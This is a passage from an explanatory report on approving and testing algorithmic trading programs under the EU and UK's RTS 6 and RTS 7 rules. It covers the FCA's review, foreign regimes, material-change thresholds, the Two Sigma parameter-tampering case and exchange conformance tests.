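Other firms had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and deployment. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, including outsourcing and training for compliance staff. Some firms gave their boards no information about deployments, including how often new programs went live. Some users of bought-in algorithms did not understand well how the supplier had developed them, so approving them meant little more than trusting the supplier.

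The FCA concluded that self-assessments had improved since its 2018 report. That is encouraging, but the comparison is rough. The 2018 report drew on reviews the FCA carried out before MiFID II took effect, when firms were still preparing for the new rules, and it included investment banks and investment managers. Some improvement was likely after seven years under the rules.

A more serious limitation is that the FCA assessed documents and procedures, and did not report whether firms with more thorough approval had fewer faulty releases or smaller losses. It also gave its findings as "some", "many" or "most" firms, without figures, so readers cannot tell whether the firms with weak testing procedures also had weak governance. The review is good evidence that firms can comply with RTS 6 and that several did not do so fully, but ten sets of documents could hardly show whether compliance prevents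 bad trades.

The interview study offers little evidence on that question. One senior manager could not think of any significant misconduct caused by a poorly approved algorithm. But the researcher recruited interviewees through professional contacts, and firms rarely publicize their failures. Citigroup's million-order incident happened that same spring, and the PRA did not describe it publicly until 2024.

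Other interviewees were less comfortable. One said their firm had hired consultants about a month before the rules took effect and asked them to do the minimum. Another admitted that their firm had deliberately slowed some algorithms to avoid the more burdensome requirements, though this might also have made the algorithms safer.

### Who approves in other countries

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a stock market to maintain controls over the orders they send, including their customers' orders. Each year, each broker's chief executive certifies that these controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The certificate covers the whole system of controls, and the chief executive does not have to approve any particular algorithm.

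FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, dealt with algorithms more directly in its Regulatory Notice 15-09 of 2015, which covers code development, testing and validation. The notice offers what *Reference Test Harness for Algorithmic Trading Platforms* calls "suggested effective practices" rather than rules. FINRA went further on qualifications. Since 2017, it has required people at its member firms who design or significantly modify algorithmic strategies for trading shares to register as securities traders, which involves passing an exam. British law has no equivalent requirement for wholesale trading, although one compliance officer in the interview study wanted one.

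The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, once proposed rules closer to RTS 6. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation AT, would have required testing and risk controls at many trading firms and given officials access to source code. Firms objected strongly to handing over code they regarded as valuable trade secrets. The commission withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted broader principles for exchanges instead.

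In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued a framework for algorithmic trading by retail investors. It requires brokers to register algorithms with the exchange, which gives each one an identifier that its orders carry. Investors who write their own programs must register them too if the programs send orders above a set rate. After delays, the regulator scheduled the framework to apply to all brokers from April 2026.

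Under Chinese stock market rules that took effect in October 2024, investors who trade by program must report details of their accounts, funds, strategies and software before they start trading, usually through their broker. High-frequency traders must report more. The authorities then know who is using a program and roughly how, but receiving a report is not the same as testing the program.

| Place | Who acts before or during trading | What they approve or receive |
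|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | A person chosen by the firm's senior management | Each new or substantially updated algorithm that leads to execution |
| US stock market | The broker's chief executive | The firm's risk controls, once a year |
| India, retail trading | The exchange | Registration of algorithms |
| China, stock market | The broker and exchange | A report on the trader, strategy and software |

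The EU and UK system is unusual in requiring a specific kind of approval for each algorithm while leaving that approval to the firm. Firms must tell regulators that they trade algorithmically, and the FCA can require a firm to describe its strategies within 14 days, but such a description is much weaker evidence than an independent test.

### Should firms test their own algorithms?

In *Algorithms put to test*, Raschner (2021) considers mandatory market simulations as a way to control trading algorithms. Requiring them would change the part of RTS 6 that leaves testing to the firm.

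A firm does not bear all the harm its mistakes cause. Citigroup's loss on its mistaken basket was tiny compared with the temporary fall in the value of European shares. Prices soon recovered, so the lasting harm was much smaller than that fall, but some people sold at the bottom. A firm that considered only its own possible losses would spend too little on preventing such events. It would also be under pressure to release a profitable algorithm quickly, and the bonuses of the staff who test the algorithm may depend on its profit.

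A firm's private tests also can't show how its competitors' algorithms would respond to its orders, even if the firm replays past prices. An exchange or public body could in principle run many firms' algorithms together in a simulated market, which might reveal dangerous reactions before they cost anyone money.

The usual reply is that outsiders know too little to approve algorithms. Regulators know even less about a firm's algorithms than its own compliance staff do, and according to the interview study, they lack the resources to examine every firm's systems fully. Brokers also struggle to check their clients' programs, because clients guard their secrets and there is an enormous amount of code. An official who had to approve thousands of algorithms might start approving them without much scrutiny, like the traders who dismissed Citigroup's pop-ups.

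This reply is a strong argument against outside review of code but a weaker one against outside simulation, because a simulator can send prices to a program and observe its orders without revealing how it works. The firm's own reviewers also sometimes know less than the reply implies. One experienced compliance specialist in the interview study could not read code, and another said that compliance staff mostly rely on what the programmer tells them.

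Outside simulation would still miss some faults, because only the broker and its client know what the program is for. An exchange could see that the pension fund's algorithm was driving up the price, but not that the client had wanted to buy slowly. The simulation would also need realistic versions of everyone else's algorithms, which firms change constantly and have good reasons to keep private. Public approval could even weaken firms' sense of responsibility, if they felt that passing the official test entitled them to stop looking for faults.

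The interview study suggests a more modest arrangement in which regulators supervise the software vendors that many brokers rely on. A vendor could test its algorithms against market data pooled from all its clients and organise joint exercises in switching them off. This would help brokers that buy their algorithms, but it would do little about firms that write their own.

ESMA has so far kept the existing approach. Its 2021 review found no fundamental problems with the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, according to Linklaters' *ESMA report proposes changes to scope of MiFID II algorithmic trading*. RTS 6 currently requires the firm to check both that an algorithm does its job and that it doesn't endanger the market. Given what each side can see, there is a good case for leaving the first check to the firm and giving the second to someone else.

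## When a change needs fresh approval

An authorisation covers one version of an algorithm, and firms change their algorithms often. The pension fund's broker may adjust a setting, add a venue and fix a bug in a single week. If every change needed the full set of tests and signatures, the broker would almost never finish approving, but if no change did, the approved program could gradually turn into a different one. Firms therefore need new testing and approval only for a material change, meaning one large enough that the old approval no longer covers the program. It is hard to decide which changes are that large.

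### Duties that a change can trigger

RTS 6 attaches several duties to changes, and the wording of the trigger varies.

| What the firm must do | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|
| Have a person designated by senior management review the change before it goes live | A material change to the production environment |
| Authorise the algorithm again | A substantial update |
| Test further | A substantial change to the trading system or to its access to a venue |
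| Record the change, its date, its author and its approver | A material change to the trading software |
| Tell the traders in charge, compliance and risk staff | Any change to what the systems do |

RTS 6 does not define "material" or "substantial", but Article 11, which contains the duty to review, requires the depth of the review to be proportionate to the size of the change. A firm can therefore comply by spending ten minutes reviewing a modest change and a month reviewing a new pricing method.

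Under Article 11, a material change to a parameter needs a review even if nobody edits the code, because the production environment includes the databases that a trading system depends on. Article 5(7), on records, instead covers changes to software, so a firm might argue that a number in a database is data and falls outside it.

The duty to tell people applies to changes of any size. Even a minor one can confuse staff who do not know about it, as happened with the price-limit warnings at Citigroup in November 2020.

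### ESMA's six kinds of change

Under the definition in ESMA's 2026 briefing, a change is material if it "may alter" how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is, or how well it complies with the rules. It treats "substantial update" as another name for the same thing. It then lists six kinds of change, which for the broker's algorithm might look like this:

- **Logic or decision rules:** the algorithm starts bidding higher when it is running out of time.
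- **Execution behaviour:** it splits parent orders into pieces of 500 shares where it used to send 300.
- **Scope:** it begins trading bonds, or shares on another exchange.
- **Risk controls:** staff raise the threshold for an alert or alter the kill switch.
- **External dependencies:** the broker changes its data supplier or its connection to a venue.
- **Adaptive capabilities:** developers retrain a machine-learning component.

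This definition is very broad. Developers usually edit a trading program to change how it behaves, so almost any edit "may" alter its behaviour. ESMA first says that testing is required after every material change, but then calls it good practice to "consider" retesting after changes of these six kinds. A broker that raises an alert threshold therefore has to consider retesting but may decide against it. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the firm.

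Whether a change needs fresh approval also depends on what the firm counts as one strategy. ESMA worries that some firms group many instruments and venues into a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands of strategies. When a strategy is defined that broadly, adding an exchange looks like part of the existing strategy. A firm with thousands of strategies may have to approve the same adjustment thousands of times. ESMA therefore defines a strategy by its trading objective and requires that supervisors be able to distinguish its behaviour from that of other strategies.

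### Some hard cases

A new parameter value can be trivial or serious. The pension fund's trader sets a price limit on every parent order, but this doesn't count as a change to the algorithm because the people who approved it expected clients to set limits. Now suppose the broker raises the maximum share of a stock's trading that a client may choose, from 20% to 50%. The code is the same, but the algorithm can now dominate trading in a stock, and nobody has tested it under those conditions.

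The natural solution is to approve a range of values for each parameter and let staff choose any value within it. The PRA's inventory of risk controls works this way, listing the values that staff may choose without authorisation. But ranges are less safe than they look, because an algorithm with ten parameters and five permitted values for each has nearly ten million possible combinations, and testers will have tried very few of them.

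Adding a new venue almost always requires new tests, because venues differ in how they accept and match orders. Rule changes at an existing venue are harder to notice. If an exchange changes how it ranks orders at the same price, the broker's resting orders may take longer to trade, even though nobody at the broker has touched the program. If approval starts only when a developer submits a change, nobody will review this one, so someone at the broker has to read the exchange's notices and submit its rule changes for approval.

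A seemingly routine change of data feed can also alter how an algorithm trades, even when the code and parameters stay as the reviewers left them. The pension fund's 10% cap let the algorithm buy 500 shares a minute in a market that traded 5,000. Suppose the old feed counted only trades on public exchanges, while the new one adds dark pools and reports 8,000 shares a minute. The algorithm now buys 800 shares a minute and finishes in 75 minutes instead of two hours. If it buys only on the public exchanges, it accounts for 16% of trading there.

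A compiler translates developers' code into instructions a machine can run. Upgrading it should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, but a new compiler can make the program faster and, with some settings, rearrange its arithmetic. Computers round decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. Standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A program that buys whenever the total exceeds 0.6 would buy only in the first case.

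ESMA's phrase "changes to the trading systems" could cover compiler upgrades, although ESMA does not mention compilers. Repeating the whole approval for each upgrade would be excessive. It takes less work to run the old and new builds on the same recorded market data and compare their orders. If the orders match, a short review is probably enough. Otherwise, someone should find out why they differ before the release.

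A bug fix changes the program's behaviour, so it can need fresh approval even if the developer means only to restore what the reviewers approved. The reviewers approved the program after seeing test results that included the bug, and staff may since have adapted to it. Suppose the program counts every purchase twice, so it stops after buying half of what it should, and traders have learned to enter double the quantity. Once a developer fixes the bug, every order entered the old way buys twice what the client wanted. Even when a fix is urgent, a firm can usually switch off a dangerous algorithm while it tests the repair, so urgency is a weak reason to skip review.

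### Releasing first and validating later

Switching an algorithm off is less attractive when clients rely on it for prices. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that works to raise standards in wholesale markets, addresses this problem in its 2024 *Statement of Good Practice* on models inside trading algorithms. A model here is a statistical or mathematical method that produces an estimate, such as the fair price of a currency. The statement is voluntary, and firms must still follow RTS 6 where it applies.

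Its eighth statement lists three things for firms to consider when deciding whether, and how thoroughly, to validate a change to a model: how much the method changes, the firm's risk rating for the model, and how much the change affects the model's inherent risk. Inherent risk is the risk of using the model before counting any controls outside it. If those outside controls are strong, the firm may leave a simple change until the next periodic validation. If markets have moved suddenly, the firm may release the change before validating it.

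In the FMSB's example, a country unexpectedly lifts its capital controls. Its currency, which used to trade rarely and with violent price moves, now trades heavily and calmly. A firm wants to update its pricing model at once, and the change is close to the threshold for a new validation under the firm's own policy. Someone designated by senior management reviews the change and decides that waiting could do significant harm. The firm releases the update, monitors it more closely than usual, and includes it in the next validation. The FMSB regards this as good practice.

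There is a strong argument for that view, because refusing the update would leave an old model running in a market its reviewers never considered, where their approval offers little assurance. The example is still debatable, though. The firm decides that the change could be material to the model without being a substantial update to the algorithm, but ESMA later gave both terms the same definition. On ESMA's reading, the firm would at least have to test and authorise a material change, even if it postponed independent validation.

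The firm also puts the model in its low-risk tier because automatic limits surround the prices it produces, even though the model is complex and the firm has a large share of the market. These limits stop absurd prices but let slightly wrong ones through. A dealer that misprices $2 billion of trades a day by 0.02% loses $400,000 a day without hitting a limit. A rating that depends on a control also becomes wrong as soon as the control fails, as Citigroup's check on repeated orders did in 2021.

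Frequent changes also make descriptions of a model go out of date. In its ninth statement, FMSB therefore asks firms to consider giving reviewers access to the source code alongside the documents. The documents should still be good enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand its purpose, workings, limits and main assumptions, but they need not be so complete that this person could rebuild it without the code. The code shows reviewers the model's current logic, but it is less helpful if the important change is to a parameter that the firm stores elsewhere.

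### Too many reviews or too few

Suppose a firm runs 40 algorithms and makes five changes a week to each. Its reviewers have a combined 150 hours a week. If they divide their time equally among all 200 changes, each gets 45 minutes, which is too long for a corrected spelling mistake and far too short for a new pricing method. If they instead spend ten minutes on each of 180 minor changes, that takes 30 hours and leaves six hours for each of the other 20 changes.

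Treating all changes alike would probably be worse in practice than these figures suggest. Reviewers who see a long run of harmless changes may start to approve them by habit, as traders dismiss pop-ups. Developers who face a queue also have a reason to save up their changes and submit ten at once. If something then goes wrong, the cause could be any of the ten changes or an interaction between any of the 45 pairs. Sending every change to a senior manager, as some firms in the FCA's 2025 review did, may be workable only where changes are few or the manager doesn't review them closely.

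A high threshold for fresh approval saves time but lets more faults through. It also gives a lot of power to whoever classifies a change, who is often the person who wants it released. A firm could set the threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the expected loss from skipping it. If a review costs $1,000 of staff time, a change with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million isn't worth reviewing, because the expected loss is $100. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $10,000 and the review is worthwhile. Nobody can tell these two changes apart without looking at them, which is a good reason to have someone other than the author look briefly at every change and to use the threshold only to decide which ones get a fuller review.

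More frequent change can also help. FMSB notes that frequent code changes can cause more errors when firms put models into use, but also that firms review and refine these models often and so find problems quickly. Whether the quicker detection outweighs the added errors presumably depends on the type of fault, since a wrong price shows up in the day's losses, whereas a slightly slower purchase may go unnoticed for months.

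### Small changes that add up

A threshold applied to each change separately can also miss a large change made up of many small ones. The PRA tells firms not to split up significant changes to get a lighter review, but small changes can also add up without any such intent. ESMA warns about the combined effect of minor recalibrations on a model's output.

Suppose the broker exempts any change of less than 1% from review. Its staff think the algorithm buys slightly too fast, so each week they reduce its speed by 0.9%. After 60 weeks, the algorithm is about 42% slower (0.991^60 ≈ 0.58), and nobody has reviewed any of the changes.

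| Cuts so far | Shares bought per minute | Change from the previous version | Change from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | none | none |
| 1 | 496 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 491 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 12 | 449 | 0.9% | 10.3% |
| 60 | 291 | 0.9% | 41.9% |

The pension fund's purchase of 60,000 shares now takes almost three and a half hours, which leaves much more time for bad news to arrive before it is complete. Small increases add up faster than small cuts, and sixty increases of 0.9% would raise a limit by 71%. The annual review might catch such gradual changes, but by then 52 weekly cuts could already have slowed the algorithm by more than a third.

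The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that received full approval. The first cut still passes, but the second brings the total to 1.8% and goes to review. If the firm finds this too strict, it can allow 5% in total, and the sixth cut will trigger a review. A light review of a small change must not reset the comparison, or the next cut would be measured from the new value and the drift would start again.

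An algorithm can drift from what people first approved even when its changes get full reviews. With a 5% allowance, the 60 cuts would produce ten full reviews, and each set of reviewers might reasonably accept a reduction of about 5%. They would notice the overall 42% reduction only if they could also see how the algorithm behaved when it was first approved. They might still accept it, but they would have considered the whole reduction.

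Small parameter changes can have large effects. If ten parameters each rise by 0.9% and their effects multiply, the result rises by 9.4%, so the firm has to assess the whole release together. A 1% change in a single parameter can also have far more than a 1% effect. Suppose a strategy buys whenever it expects a gain of at least 0.100%, and thousands of its forecasts lie just below that. Lowering the threshold to 0.099% could multiply its trades. Running the old and new versions on the same recorded data and comparing their orders and positions is therefore a better test than measuring parameter changes, and it is close to ESMA's concern with output.

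Requiring fresh approval for changes works only if the firm has kept a complete copy of the approved version, including its parameters, and can prevent people from changing the live version without being noticed.

### Two Sigma's open database

Two Sigma, a large investment manager in New York, builds models that forecast the prices of shares and other instruments, and uses the forecasts to decide what to trade for clients. According to a January 2025 order that settled a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against the firm, Two Sigma kept the code of each approved model in a locked file, but the model took its parameters from a database that numerous employees could alter freely.

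The firm had a full approval procedure for changes and a shorter one for changes that met a "smallness" threshold. Both depended on people submitting their changes, so a researcher with access to the database could bypass them. Some requests did go to other staff as work orders called tickets, but staff carried these out without reviewing the changes.

Two Sigma employees had pointed out the weakness by 2019. The firm took four years to deal with it, according to the account of the order in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). In the meantime, one researcher altered fourteen models after they were approved. The changes gained some clients more than $400 million and lost others about $165 million. Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties.

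As a group, clients therefore made at least $235 million from trades that the firm had not meant to make. That does not excuse the trades, because the clients who lost money had no share in the others' gains. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) also reports that Two Sigma's own employees invest in some of the winning funds. The profits may have made the problem harder to find, since a firm that checks for faults by looking for losses has little reason to investigate a model that seems to be doing well.

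The price and order limits that the FMSB relies on would have been a poor defence here. They catch orders that are wrong in themselves, but an ordinary order for a sound stock at the market price can still be one that the approved model would never have produced. Reading the locked code would have revealed nothing either. A program could have caught the change much more simply by comparing the live parameters with the approved ones every night and reporting any difference to someone outside the research team. The approved copy would have to be stored where researchers could not edit it, or they could change both.

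### The charges against the researcher

The SEC's settlement with Two Sigma concerned the firm's failings, not whether its researcher, Jian Wu, committed fraud. No court has decided that question. Wu worked at Two Sigma from 2018, and the firm suspended him in August 2023. The authorities brought two cases against him on 11 September 2025.

One is a civil case, summarised in the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The complaint alleges that Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, and that he told Two Sigma they produced unique forecasts when the changes had made them effectively copy forecasts from its other models.

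Copying between models could distort a firm's trading. Suppose a firm averages its models' forecasts, and one model forecasts that a share will rise 2% while another forecasts a 1% fall. The average is a rise of 0.5%. If a third model secretly copies the first, the average doubles to 1%, and the firm buys more of the share because it believes the third forecast is independent. Two Sigma's actual method was no doubt more complicated, but the SEC alleges a similar result, in which the firm traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. The SEC wants Wu to give up the alleged gains, pay a penalty and leave the investment advice business.

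The other case is criminal. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that Wu was charged with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each carrying a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that Wu changed the models to increase his pay, which reached about $23 million for 2022, up from what he said was $2.8 million the year before.

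The indictment also alleges that Wu tested models on data that was misleading about how they would perform. If so, the original approvals were unsound too, and comparing later versions with the approved ones would not have exposed the problem. Prosecutors also say Wu made further unauthorised changes after the firm discovered the scheme, to hide the earlier ones. A record of changes that researchers could not edit would have made the earlier changes much harder to hide.

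Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and West Side Spirit reported two weeks later that he was still missing. There appear to be no reports since then of an arrest, a plea or a trial.

Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing quoted by ThinkAdvisor, he blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's order supports his complaint about weak controls, but that doesn't make him innocent, since he could have exploited them. If researchers did commonly change their models this way, that might help Wu argue that he didn't intend to deceive. It would also point to a wider problem with Two Sigma's approvals, because other models may have been trading with unapproved parameters too.

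## Conformance tests with exchanges

Even a sound program that hasn't changed since the firm approved it may not work with the exchange's systems, so RTS 6 requires a conformance test to check that it does. Unlike most of release approval, this test takes place on the exchange's test system and under its rules, which makes it the closest thing in European law to an outside examination of a trading algorithm.

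### What the test checks

Article 6 of *Resilience of Trading Systems* limits the test to "basic elements". The firm must verify that its program interacts with the venue's matching logic as intended and adequately processes the data it downloads from the venue.

Matching logic is the set of rules a venue uses to pair buyers with sellers. Suppose one buyer bids $25 for 900 shares, the pension fund's algorithm then bids $25 for 300, and someone sells 1,000 shares at that price. The fund gets 100 shares if the exchange fills the earliest order first, and 250 if it divides the shares in proportion to order size. A program written for the first kind of exchange would buy faster than its developers expected if it ran on the second.

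The data include prices, completed trades and the list of instruments open for trading. Mistakes can be as simple as using the wrong unit. The London Stock Exchange quotes most shares in pence, so a program that expects pounds would read the price of a £25 share as £2,500.

### When a firm must test again

A firm must run the test when it first connects to a venue and before it deploys or materially updates an algorithm. It must test again when the venue materially changes its own systems, such as with a new software release. For example, the *T7 Release 15.0 Preliminary Release Notes* from Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, describe changes to the interfaces for members' orders and market data.

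Some firms reach a venue through another firm's systems, which is called direct market access. They test against that firm's systems instead, and repeat the test when those systems change materially. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), which draws on a public consultation, includes a suggestion to drop tests with the venue for algorithms that connect only indirectly, for example through a gateway. A gateway is a program that translates a firm's internal messages into the venue's format, so one tested gateway could serve many algorithms. This would avoid a lot of repeated testing, but at least one test should include the algorithm, because a gateway can correctly pass on a rejection that the algorithm then fails to respond to.

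### From log-on to recovery

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), the standard for trading venues known as RTS 7, sets the minimum content of the test. The test must cover submitting, changing and cancelling orders, downloading data, losing the connection or the data feed, and recovering afterwards.

Each exchange writes its own script around this list. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review said procedures differed significantly from venue to venue. Message formats also differ, and developers have to learn them from each exchange's manuals. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Release 15.0 Enhanced Trading Interface (ETI) Manual* (2026), which covers one of the interfaces to Eurex, is 79 pages long.

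A script for the pension fund's broker might go like this:

| Step | What a correct program does | A fault the step could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Log on | Opens a session and downloads the list of shares | Uses a message format that the exchange has retired |
| New order | Bids for 200 shares and records the exchange's acknowledgement | Sends the price in the wrong unit |
| Amend | Cuts the order to 150 shares | Places a second order and leaves the first one open |
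| Partial fill | Records 50 shares bought and 100 still to buy | Treats the whole order as complete |
| Cancel | Withdraws the other 100 and waits for confirmation | Ignores a fill that arrived just before the cancellation |
| Rejection | Records the refusal and alerts a trader | Sends the same order again and again |
| Message cap | Slows down when it reaches the exchange's limit | Saves up orders and sends them late, at old prices |
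| Suspended share | Stops sending orders for it | Keeps trying to trade |
| Disconnection | Stops trading and marks its open orders as uncertain | Carries on as if those orders were still open |
| Recovery | Logs on, collects the messages it missed and resumes | Buys the same shares twice |

RTS 7 does not list rejections or partial fills by name, but a test of order submission would be poor without them.

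The last two steps are probably the hardest to get right. Many exchanges can cancel a member's open orders automatically when its connection drops. Suppose the algorithm is bidding for 200 shares. The exchange fills 80 of them, the connection fails before the algorithm receives the report, and the exchange cancels the remaining 120. If the program treats all 200 shares as cancelled when it reconnects, it orders 200 again and the fund ends up with 80 too many. The error is small for one client, but a lost connection can affect every order at once. The broker that Beason and Wahal studied had nearly 400 parent orders in progress at a typical moment, and an error of 80 shares on each would total nearly 32,000 shares.

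### What the exchange has to do

Under RTS 7, the exchange must require the conformance test and host it. The exchange must also provide a test system separate from the live one, with knowledgeable staff and instruments that represent every class it trades. The system must be open during market hours or at regular times scheduled in advance. Members must use this system for the test, not a copy of the exchange that they built themselves.

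Conformance testing is also a condition of using the exchange's electronic systems. The exchange assesses its members' compliance with these conditions once a year, more closely for those whose trading could do more damage, and it can suspend or expel a member that does not comply. But it sends the results of each test only to the firm that took it, not to the other members who will trade against the program.

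The firm therefore needs to keep good records of its own. If it cannot find a test report, it has trouble showing which version of the program passed. The FCA found that most of the firms it reviewed complied with Article 6, and that some ran many more tests than the venue required. Others had poorly defined procedures, which sometimes led to poor records.

RTS 7 also requires a separate certificate on disorderly trading. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a member must certify to the exchange that it has tested the algorithm to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly conditions, and must explain how it did the testing. The exchange must provide a place to test, though members do not have to use it. This can be a realistic simulation of its market or, more cheaply, a set of test symbols, which are made-up instruments that members can trade without affecting real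 ones.

The exchange doesn't have to judge whether the member's method was adequate or what the test found. If a member writes that it replayed a week of old prices, the exchange can file the certificate without asking which week. The certificate is therefore only the member's own account of its testing, with no independent check. It still has some value, because a person who has to describe a test in writing is less likely to skip it. In April 2025 ESMA proposed a replacement for RTS 7 that would leave the conformance test and the certificate almost unchanged.

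One practical reason for asking so little of the exchange is that a conformance test shows it only the program's messages, such as a bid for 300 shares at $25.10 and a cancellation two seconds later. The exchange does not see the parent order, the client's price limit or the calculation that produced the bid, so it cannot tell whether the bid is part of a careful purchase or comes from a program stuck in a loop. Once the program is live, RTS 7 requires the exchange to monitor its orders in real time, alongside everyone else's. This may reveal a flood of orders, but the exchange still cannot see the strategy behind them.

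### What firms and exchanges told ESMA

In the 2021 review, exchanges and trading firms disagreed about who should be responsible for an algorithm's behaviour. Exchanges generally said that only the firm can establish whether its algorithm is sound, and that their role is to provide a test system and ask for confirmation. Trading firms replied that proper testing depends mainly on the exchanges' facilities, because an exchange can best simulate its own market.

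A firm can't reproduce an exchange's matching system exactly, and an exchange can't reproduce the other venues and data sources that an algorithm uses at the same time. Most respondents who commented on the overlap between firms' and exchanges' duties thought it useful because it did not put the whole burden on either side. But the overlap could also let each side assume that the other is doing the difficult part. ESMA noted that a number of firms seemed unaware that they had to explain their testing to the exchange, apparently because this duty appears only in the standard for venues. This suggests that some exchanges had not pressed firms for an explanation.

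Most respondents considered the test systems fit for purpose, particularly for basic functions, but most also wanted improvements. Some said the systems suited only connection tests, simple algorithms and some stress testing. A large group complained that conditions were unrealistic and asked for better data, real instrument names instead of mock ones, the same message capacity as the live system, and enough buyers and sellers to trade with. An order sent to an empty test market may never trade, so the program's response to a fill goes untested unless someone arranges a trade.

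Respondents also complained that some test systems were open for too few hours, which delayed releases, and that some exchanges charged for them, which gives members a reason to test less. A couple of respondents wanted two systems available at the same time, one running the exchange's current software and the other its next release. Eurex now offers an around-the-clock cloud service, scheduled to start on 31 July 2026 for its latest release. A member can start predefined market scenarios in it without sharing the system with others. Eurex charges for the service by the hour, so it addresses the complaint about opening hours but not the one about charges.

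The most worrying comment was that firms sometimes build special versions of their software just to pass the certification test. Suppose the exchange's script requires the program to amend an order, but the broker's algorithm always cancels and replaces orders instead. A developer adds an amend function to pass the test and leaves it out of the live version. The exchange has then tested a program that will never trade, and the broker's approval of the live version relies partly on that test. Letting firms skip tests of functions they don't use would be more honest and less work.

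ESMA concluded that the testing rules had met their objectives and promised to consider improvements at a later review. Respondents had pointed out that markets coped with the violent price swings of early 2020 without major problems from algorithmic trading firms. This is fair evidence that exchanges' systems can handle heavy loads, but much weaker evidence about the value of testing members' programs, because faults that cost one firm money often stay private and the respondents had an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

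### A program that never stops buying

Passing a conformance test shows that the program uses the exchange's protocol correctly, but not that it trades sensibly.

Suppose a developer leaves out the line that stops the pension fund's algorithm at 60,000 shares. The program then buys 300 shares every second, in correctly formed messages, for as long as the market is open. It still passes every step of the conformance test. It logs on, places an order, amends it, cancels it and handles a rejection correctly. When the exchange cuts the connection, the program reconnects, works out exactly what it has bought and resumes.

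On its first morning, the algorithm buys the fund's 60,000 shares in 200 seconds and keeps buying. If nothing stopped it, by the close, 390 minutes after the opening, it would have bought about seven million shares, worth $175 million even if the price stayed at $25. The firm's own limits should stop it long before then. But the algorithm passed the conformance test because it can recover from a failed connection, and that ability makes it more dangerous. A program without it might have stopped for good the first time its connection failed.

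Exchange staff could watch the whole test and not object, since some clients do want seven million shares. A longer script would not help much unless the exchange knew how many shares the client had ordered.

Certification against disorderly trading should reveal the fault in this program, provided that the firm runs its own test for more than 200 seconds. It would not reveal the fault in a milder version that spread its purchases over the day and bought 70,000 shares when the client had ordered 60,000. The firm could honestly certify that version because it would not disturb anyone else's trading, but the client would still own 10,000 shares, worth $250,000, that it never ordered.

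### Faults that the test does catch

A sensible strategy can do as much harm as a bad one if the program mishandles messages to or from the exchange. A program that misses a fill buys the same shares again, and one that treats a rejection as no response may resend its order thousands of times. These faults can occur in ordinary market conditions, so they are likely to appear soon after release and recur until someone fixes them. A short test can find many of them before any money is at stake.

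The exchange's system can also expose mistakes that the firm's own tests miss because they contain the same mistakes. Suppose the broker's developers misread the manual and think that an amended order keeps its place in the queue, when on this exchange it goes to the back. If they also build the test simulator, they will build the same mistake into it, and the program will pass. One response to ESMA's consultation similarly said that developers who test their own code apply the same interpretation of the requirements twice. The exchange's test system moves the amended order to the back of the queue, so the mistake can show up there.

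Even a simple rejection can be worth testing. A test script with an oversized order would have shown Citigroup's staff in advance that the exchange would reject orders as large as the matching pair of May 2018, but it would not have shown them how to respond.

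## Testing how an algorithm behaves before release

A firm has to test for itself whether its program trades sensibly, because a conformance test does not check this. Developers usually test single calculations first and work up to whole simulated markets, because the small tests take seconds and catch simple mistakes before the slower tests begin.

### From single calculations to recorded markets

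A unit test checks one small piece of code against an answer worked out beforehand. If the market traded 5,000 shares in the last minute and the pension fund's cap is 10%, the code that sets the pace should return 500. Other unit tests might give it a volume of zero or leave out the price. If someone had written a test with no price, it would have exposed the default of -1 that misled Citigroup's trader. But every piece can pass its tests and the program can still fail, for instance because one piece counts in shares and the next in lots of 100.

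A backtest runs the whole program on past prices and adds up what it would have made or lost. The simplest kind assumes that every order trades at the last price or at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, 2019). This assumption overstates the profits of strategies that trade often for small gains. Suppose buyers bid $24.99 and sellers ask $25.01. A strategy that buys at the $25.00 midpoint and sells at $25.005 makes half a cent a share in the backtest. If the live program has to pay the asking price and still sells at $25.005, it loses half a cent a share. On a million shares, the live program would lose $5,000 instead of making the $5,000 shown in the backtest.

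In a more exacting test, a simulator replays every event in an exchange's order book (its list of outstanding buy and sell orders) and matches the program's orders against the recorded ones. Balch and colleagues' recording of a single hour contained 86,615 events. Replay can show whether a program keeps up with real traffic, how long its orders wait in the book, and what it does when sellers suddenly disappear.

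### Why replay fails for an algorithm that moves prices

Replaying a recorded trading day doesn't show how sellers would react to the algorithm's orders. If the fund's algorithm buys 60,000 shares in a replay, the recorded offers stay the same, whereas some real sellers would notice the steady buying and raise their prices. Replay therefore makes large purchases look cheaper than they would be, and the result becomes more misleading the more aggressively the algorithm buys.

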